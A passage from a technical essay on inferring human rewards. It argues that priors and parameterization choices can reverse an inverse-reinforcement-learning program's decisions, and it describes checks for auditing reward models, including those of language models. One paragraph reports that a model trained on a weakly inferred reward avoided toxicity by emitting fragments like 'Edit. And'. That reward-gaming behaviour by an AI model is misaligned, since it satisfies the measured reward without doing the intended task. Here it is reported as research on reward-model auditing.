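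Most people would choose the fourth explanation. The second closely resembles what the program with a prior on Q-values inferred in the earlier example. Watching the person in more environments doesn't rule out the first three, because an observer can extend them to cover whatever the person does there.

To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Their argument has four steps:

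1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour also produces the policy, by applying the planner to the rewards. This takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. The first three explanations in the table take very little code to build from the policy, so they are close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes little code, so someone who wants to be in A and someone who wants to avoid it get explanations of similar length.
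4. A reasonable explanation of a real person is probably longer than the minimum, because it has to specify exactly how the person's biases work.

They support the last step with examples of how detailed biases are. A full account of anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on people's judgements, would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and would have to separate it from taste. The blog post *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a hypothetical bidder who values their favourite kind of chocolate at €40 and the other kind at €30, but is also prone to anchoring. If an observer has seen the bidder bid on milk chocolate only after hearing a high number, and on dark only after a low one, either taste or anchoring could explain a higher bid for milk.

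Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the first explanation among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards doesn't help either, because the explanations at the top of the table each make one of the two trivial. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would rule those out, but it would still allow an explanation that uses the first for half of the situations and the second for the rest.

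### Replies to the argument

Critics have objected that the argument would also prevent physicists from finding the laws of nature. Physicists explain events with laws and a starting state. One degenerate explanation has an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Another puts the whole history into the starting state and has a law that does nothing. These explanations are as easy to build from the history of the world as the degenerate planners are from a policy, yet most people think simplicity is a good guide in physics.

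Critics also point out that the fourth step compares the wrong things. If the brain works by planning for rewards with certain biases, a reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. It would then be shorter than the degenerate explanations, which must add something to the shortest description of the policy.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests an answer to the comparison with physics. People usually attribute preferences to others to predict their behaviour, but a program that serves someone needs to know their preferences to satisfy them. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, someone who only wants predictions can use either. But a program that acts on the fourth explanation takes the person to A, while one that acts on the fifth keeps them away from it.

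The critics are right about the fourth step, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture and support mostly with qualitative arguments. The third step doesn't depend on it. But explanations of "similar length" can still differ greatly in probability. A common simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so an explanation that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. Such a prior could therefore strongly favour the fourth explanation over the fifth.

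Which explanation a simplicity prior favors depends on the programming language, much as a flat prior depends on the choice of variables. If "pick the best" is a shorter instruction than "pick the worst" in that language, the prior favors the fourth explanation. If it is longer, the prior may favor the fifth. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result is false in some languages, because a language could abbreviate the correct explanation to a single symbol. They restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps for building one explanation from another are all short, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

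Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a program meant to need few of them. The program starts with a planner close to the Boltzmann model and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. Starting there amounts to assuming that people are roughly rational.

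Evidence about how people reach their decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she estimated her chances from the cards, she expected to win and probably wants the money, but if she estimated them from Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and probably wants to please him. To use this evidence, however, an observer has to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

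### Combining beliefs from several places

No single place is right for every designer, because a designer may know something about any of these quantities. The same designer might have records of how often people stay put and also believe that most objects in a room don't matter to the people in it. Using only one would waste the other, but combining them can go wrong in several ways.

The simplest mistake is to state beliefs about rewards and beliefs about policies as if they were unrelated. The philosopher Climenhaga points out that some probabilities follow from others, just as an object's weight follows from its mass and the strength of gravity. In the two-room example, independent standard normal rewards give staying put a probability of 2.4%. A designer who also gives each of the four policies 25% holds contradictory beliefs, which no prior can satisfy.

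Another mistake is to multiply the two densities and rescale the result. The answer then depends on which variables the designer uses for the multiplication. Suppose two observers of a single pair of buttons both have a flat prior on p, the probability of pressing green. Multiplying their densities on the p scale gives a flat prior again. On the log-odds scale, each density is p(1 − p), so the product is p²(1 − p)². Converted back to the p scale, this is proportional to p(1 − p), as if the observers had already seen one green press and one red one. After three green presses out of four, the posterior mean is 0.625 instead of the 0.667 that each observer's own prior gives.

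Multiplying two observers' priors can also count the same knowledge twice. If both have the same standard normal prior on the log-odds, the product has a standard deviation of 0.71, so they become more confident without learning anything.

If the designer converts both priors to the same variables before averaging their densities, the resulting prior doesn't depend on which variables the designer chose. A change of variables multiplies both densities by the same Jacobian, so it multiplies their average by that Jacobian too. The average represents uncertainty about which prior is right. Huemer similarly proposes handling disputes about which level of explanation is basic by assigning probabilities first to the competing theories and then to the possibilities within each.

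With equal weights on a prior with independent Q-values and a prior with independent rewards, staying put has a probability of 13.7%. Both priors give nearly the same density to the frequencies of the person who presses green 73% of the time in A and red 73% of the time in B, so even unlimited data leave the weights at 52% for the prior on Q-values and 48% for the prior on rewards. After the electrician rewires B, staying there has an average value of 0.39 and going to A has 1.76, so the program takes the person to A.

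But if the designer widens the prior on rewards to a standard deviation of 10, that prior's weight falls to about 1%, because it spreads its probability over much stronger preferences than this person shows. The program then leaves the person in B. Changing the width of either prior did not affect the decision when the program used that prior alone, but it can reverse the decision when the program averages the two.

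A designer who has good records of behaviour can instead use them to set the probability of each policy, and use beliefs about rewards to set the probabilities of the rewards given each policy. If the four policies are equally common in the records, the designer starts with a prior in which rewards are independent and multiplies its density by about 10 wherever staying put is optimal, by 0.82 wherever keeping moving is optimal, and by 0.74 wherever settling is.

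The result is a proper prior that matches the records, but its rewards are no longer independent, so the designer must give up part of that belief. This seems the right part to give up, since the records contradict what it implied about behaviour. For the person who presses 73% green in A and 73% red in B, the program reaches the same conclusions as with independent rewards and takes the person to A after the rewiring.

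## How can one check whether a conclusion rests on the parameterization?

After choosing a prior, a designer can still test how much of the program's conclusion comes from it. The six checks below begin with reading the code and end with comparing decisions. In the example of the two rooms, the conclusion to test is what the program should do for the person in room B after the electrician swaps the buttons there.

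### 1. Record where every assumption sits

The record should list each prior, penalty and starting point, and the variables in which the designer stated it. Software sets some of these by default. For example, the statistics package brms puts flat priors on regression coefficients, as Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) mention in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*.

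*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents a program meant to infer what a language model's training rewarded by comparing texts the model wrote before and after training. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of a text, and every weight has the same bell-curve prior centred on zero. The paper describes this prior as an initial belief that no feature is more important than any other.

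That belief depends on the units of the features, which Bou and colleagues first rescale to a common spread. If one feature had kept ten times the spread of the others, the same prior would have let it affect the reward ten times as much. The record for this program therefore includes the language model that supplies the features, the averaging of those features over each text, the rescaling, the width of the bell curve and the fixed scale in the choice formula.

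### 2. Simulate what the priors imply

In a prior predictive check, an analyst draws hypotheses from the prior, simulates data from each and asks whether the results look possible. In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017), Gabry, Simpson and colleagues recommend flipping through many simulated datasets. They did this for a model that predicts fine-particle air pollution from satellite measurements. Priors that analysts often call vague produced pollution levels that could not occur on Earth. Tighter priors, centred on the assumption that the satellite measurements are roughly right, still allowed concentrations above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, so they hardly restricted the model.

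Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, apply the same test to a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had girls 8 percentage points more often than the others. With a uniform prior on the difference, the probability that such parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. But the proportion of girls hardly varies between human populations, and a prior that reflects this shrinks the best estimate of the difference to less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Moving the uniform prior to the log-odds would have changed almost nothing, because all the probabilities are close to one half, so the original conclusion rested on the prior being flat rather than on the choice between these scales.

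In the two rooms, we can simulate people from each of the two standard normal priors.

| Implied belief about people | Prior on Q-values | Prior on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Red is the better button in A | 50% | 64% |
| Green is the better button in both rooms | 25% | 2.4% |
| In A, presses one button over 90% of the time | 12% | 22% |

Someone who has watched visitors use the rooms could say which column looks more familiar. The second row separates the priors much more clearly than the first, which supports Gelman and colleagues' warning against checking a prior one parameter at a time. The choice of chart matters too. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that common visual checks can mislead when their hidden assumptions don't fit the data.

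Simulated presses test only what a prior implies about behaviour, so the designer should also simulate answers to the question the program will have to answer. Among people who press green 73% of the time in A and red 73% of the time in B, the prior on Q-values implies that 46% would be better off going to A after the rewiring, while the prior on rewards implies 70%. A designer who finds one of these figures absurd has a reason to doubt that prior, which simulated presses could not have provided.

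### 3. Refit with a comparable prior in another space

The designer can refit the model in new variables in two ways. The first is to convert the prior to the new variables with the Jacobian. The posterior should then stay the same, so any difference suggests a missing determinant or a sampler that stopped too soon. The second is to put the same kind of prior directly on the new variables and change nothing else, so that any difference comes from the change in prior beliefs. No IRL researchers appear to have published this second experiment.

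For the second refit, the designer must choose a standard deviation for the independent rewards. One option is about 1.05, the average spread that standard normal Q-values give the four rewards. Another is to match the proportion of people who press one button in A more than 90% of the time. That requires a standard deviation of about 0.77, because a reward for staying in a room adds up over many presses and makes people more decisive. Matching behaviour is usually better, because designers tend to have more evidence about it.

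In the two rooms, this refit reverses the decision at any width. For a language model, one can similarly train an explicit and an implicit reward model on the same comparisons and look for responses that they rank differently, such as reworded ones.

### 4. Strengthen and weaken the prior

Refitting a large model many times is slow. Kallioinen and colleagues avoid it by raising the prior density to a power α close to 1. Values above 1 strengthen the prior and values below 1 weaken it. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by √α. The program can reuse the samples it already has by giving each sampled hypothesis θ the weight

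w(θ) = p(θ)^(α − 1)

where p(θ) is its prior density. Doing the same with the likelihood imitates having more or fewer data. The method then measures how far the posterior moves for each doubling of α, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity.

If the posterior is sensitive to the likelihood but not to the prior, the data dominate. If it is sensitive to both, the prior and the likelihood may conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior and barely to the likelihood, the data provide little information about that quantity.

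Kallioinen and colleagues tested power-scaling on a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements. They gave every coefficient the same standard normal prior. The estimates looked reasonable, but power-scaling flagged the wrist coefficient, with a prior sensitivity of 0.12. Wrist size varies much less than waist size (the variances were 0.83 and 102.65), so a realistic wrist effect needs a larger coefficient, which was unlikely under the prior. After they rescaled the priors to the spread of each measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared. They caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop, because a prior based on real knowledge may legitimately conflict with the data.

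Power-scaling is less useful for detecting a dependence on the parameterization. In the two rooms, doubling α leaves the average rewards unchanged and narrows their spread by 29%. A change of that size roughly corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, so the diagnostic might not raise a warning. The program with the prior on rewards becomes more confident that the person should go to A (77% instead of 70%), and the program with the prior on Q-values becomes more confident that they should stay. Strengthening or weakening either prior never makes its program switch to the other program's decision.

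The result also depends on which variable the analyst uses when scaling the prior. Suppose a person presses green three times out of four, and the prior is flat on p, the probability of pressing green. Scaling this prior leaves the posterior mean at 0.667, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant, so the prior seems to have no influence. On the log-odds scale, the same prior is a bell-shaped curve, and halving α gives a posterior mean of 0.70, while doubling it gives 0.625. Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't test flat priors, and that the absence of a warning shows only that the posterior is insensitive to this one kind of change.

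### 5. Bound what the data cannot revise

The prior on rewards given the policy stays the same however long the observer watches, so an audit should treat it separately. Giacomini and Kitagawa devised a method for this, which economists use when data can only narrow the answer to a set of possibilities. It keeps a single prior on the part that the data can revise and considers every possible prior on the rest. One prior is enough for the revisable part because, as *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) explains, that prior's influence disappears as data accumulate.

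The method gives a range of posterior means instead of a single one. According to *SVARs with breaks* (2024), as the amount of data grows, this range converges to the smallest interval that contains every value compatible with the data. An auditor can also compute the lowest probability that any of the priors would give to a conclusion, as *Projection Inference for set-identified SVARs* (2025) does.

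Sometimes the range is narrow, and the conclusion passes the check. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), the estimated effects of a disruption to oil supply hardly changed when the analysis allowed every prior on the part that the data cannot revise. The paper also notes that in some other applications, much of the apparent information came from that part of the prior.

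The two rooms contain examples of both. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that behaviour determines the difference in value between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. With the original wiring, going from B to A and staying there is worth exactly 10 more than staying in B, under both programs' rewards and under every other reward function that fits the presses. The result does not extend to new dynamics. After the rewiring, the advantage of going to A over staying in B is

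9.9 × (V_A − V_B) − 1

where V_A and V_B are the values of being in each room under the original wiring. The presses provide no information about V_A − V_B, so the bounds run from minus infinity to plus infinity.

Limits on the size of the rewards would make the bounds finite, but the designer has to state the limits in some set of variables. The table gives the largest loss each plan could cause compared with the other, given only the person's exact behaviour and the limits.

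| Assumed limits | Largest loss from staying in B | Largest loss from going to A |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward is between −1 and 1 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Every original Q-value is between −1 and 1 | 8.9 | 10.9 |

A cautious auditor might pick the plan with the smaller worst loss. That auditor takes the person to A if the limits are on rewards, but leaves them in B if the limits are on Q-values, and widening the limits doesn't change either decision. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) develops a related rule for economic policy, based on regret across all priors on the unrevisable part. Considering every prior removes the need to choose a density, but the designer still has to decide which hypotheses are possible, and in this example that decision brings back the original disagreement.

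One can also put the prior only on the choice probabilities and report the whole set of explanations that fit them, as *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) does. If the posterior gives a high probability to the set being empty, the designer's assumptions conflict with the data. This would happen if a designer assumed that only the room matters and observed the person who presses green 87% of the time in A and red 71% of the time in B.

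Assumptions about the noise in people's choices should be checked the same way. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that economists use their assumption about the distribution of unseen influences twice, first to estimate what people want and then to predict what they would do under new conditions.

### 6. Compare the decisions

Two reward functions can look very different and lead to the same actions, or look similar and lead to opposite ones. The most direct comparison is therefore to act on one and score the result with the other. Regret is the discounted reward lost by doing so. For the person in B after the rewiring, using each program's average rewards:

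| What the program does | Regret if the prior on Q-values gave the true rewards | Regret if the prior on rewards gave the true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person in B | 0 | 3.92 |
| Takes the person to A | 1.0 | 0 |

Because one error is worse than the other, an observer who considers only these two reward functions should take the person to A unless they are at least 80% confident in the one from the prior on Q-values. In the original rooms, both programs choose the same plan with zero regret, so a test there would not have revealed a problem.

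Computing regret requires finding the best policy for each reward function in each environment, which is often expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure the distance between reward functions directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called EPIC. It starts by removing potential shaping, which it does by replacing each reward with

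C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γ m̄

Here m(s) is the average reward for moves that start in s, and m̄ is the average over all states. Shaping changes these averages just enough to cancel its effect on R. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of standardized rewards over a chosen collection of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

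With all states and buttons weighted equally, the two programs' rewards become:

| Move | Prior on Q-values | Prior on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A, green, stays in A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, red, goes to B | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B, green, stays in B (old wiring) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B, red, goes to A (old wiring) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, green, goes to A (new wiring) | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| B, red, stays in B (new wiring) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

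The EPIC distance is 0 over the four moves that were possible under the old wiring and 0.33 over the four that are possible under the new wiring. To detect the disagreement, the auditor has to include moves that the person never made.

Gleave and colleagues found the same weakness in a maze. They designed a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true one except near a decoy that gives more reward than the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured over the moves of an expert, who never goes near the decoy, and 0.397 when measured over a mixture of expert and random moves. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

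They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret even under new dynamics, as long as the chosen moves cover those the policies will make. This limit can be too loose to help. In the rewired rooms it is about 79, but the best and worst plans for the person differ by only 7.1.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's guarantee depends on the size of the reward numbers and not on how much is at stake between the best and worst policies. Their alternative, a family of distances, uses the dynamics of the environment in which the reward function will operate. One version replaces each reward with its expected value, after adjusting for the values V of the two states under some fixed policy, such as pressing buttons at random:

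c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ V(s′) ]

It then divides the results by their overall size and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret. In the two rooms, this version gives a distance of 0 under the old wiring and 0.67 under the new, out of a maximum of 2.

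Skalse and colleagues compared these measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, and EPIC had 0.78, but EPIC's correlation fell to 0.05 with a different way of measuring size. Distances estimated from samples can also be far too high. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimates still put five hand-written reward functions in the right order.

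Both distances are designed to ignore shaping and scale, because neither changes which policy is best. But some decisions depend on shaping or scale. One example is a program that chooses which room to place the person in before they start pressing. Under the old wiring, the rewards from one prior favour A by 0.5 and those from the other favour neither, yet both distances are 0. Scale matters when a program has to weigh this person's interests against someone else's. The distances are also symmetric, so they can't show that one of the two mistakes in the rewired room is almost four times as bad as the other.

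### Auditing large reward models

Some of these checks transfer to language models more easily than others. The inventory takes no computation, and simulating the prior takes little when the reward is a weighted sum. Suppose an auditor uses 2,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and puts a standard normal prior on every weight. The difference in reward between two unrelated texts then has a standard deviation of about 63, so before seeing any data the auditor expects near-certain preferences between almost all pairs.

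For their main audit, Bou and colleagues first trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Because they knew the true reward, they could check the inferred one against it. The inferred reward scored the trained model's text higher in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and in 77% for the largest. Training the original model on the inferred reward reduced its toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward had. An inferred reward based on only a fifth of the data did much worse, because the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And".

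That last test is a version of the sixth check and the strongest part of the audit. The evidence that the data had removed the ambiguity is weaker. Bou and colleagues split the data into five batches, updated the posterior after each, and took its shrinking volume as a sign that fewer reward functions remained possible. But their approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity an auditor is looking for.

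Suppose two features always rise and fall together in the data. The comparisons can then be used to estimate the sum of their weights, but not the difference. With standard normal priors and enough data to shrink each weight's approximate standard deviation to 0.1, the approximation gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.14. The correct figure is 1.41, the same as before any data. The reported volume keeps shrinking as data accumulate, even though the true uncertainty about the difference stays the same.

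If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an auditor could test directly whether a conclusion rests on the parameterization. Each training comparison provides information about one direction in feature space, the difference between the two texts' features. For a new pair of texts, the auditor can split this difference into a part that is a combination of the training differences and a remainder whose reward depends only on the prior. This version of the fifth check needs only linear algebra, but it takes the features as given, so the auditor should repeat it with features from another language model.

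Power-scaling is harder to transfer because it needs samples from a posterior, and most reward models are single estimates. Developers can instead change the strength of the penalty and retrain. Exact EPIC distances are also impractical for language models because they require the reward for every possible move. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this is feasible only in small environments. Auditors therefore have to rely on samples, which can miss relevant cases, as the Mirage example shows.

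### What agreement between models can show

Every check after the first compares the program with alternatives that the auditor chooses. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models from different methods by the distance between them, and argue that larger groups are more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. This is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes, but methods that share an assumption will agree whether or not it is true.

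The number of analyses that agree on a conclusion means little. In the two-room example, the person ends up in A after the rewiring under three analyses: the prior on rewards, the assumption that red gives no reward, and the assumption that only the room matters. The person stays in B under three others: the prior on Q-values, the assumption that green gives no reward, and the assumption that the person never thinks ahead. An auditor could produce a majority for either outcome by adding a few slight variants of one analysis, much as adding red buses changes the predicted share of commuters who drive.

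Disagreement is more informative, because one believable alternative that reverses the decision shows that the decision depends on the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends severe tests, which are checks that a model is likely to fail if it would mislead us about the questions we care about most. If a program is set to take the person to A, a severe test would be to look for a believable prior under which they are better off in B, and then to ask the person, or watch them in the rewired room, before moving them.
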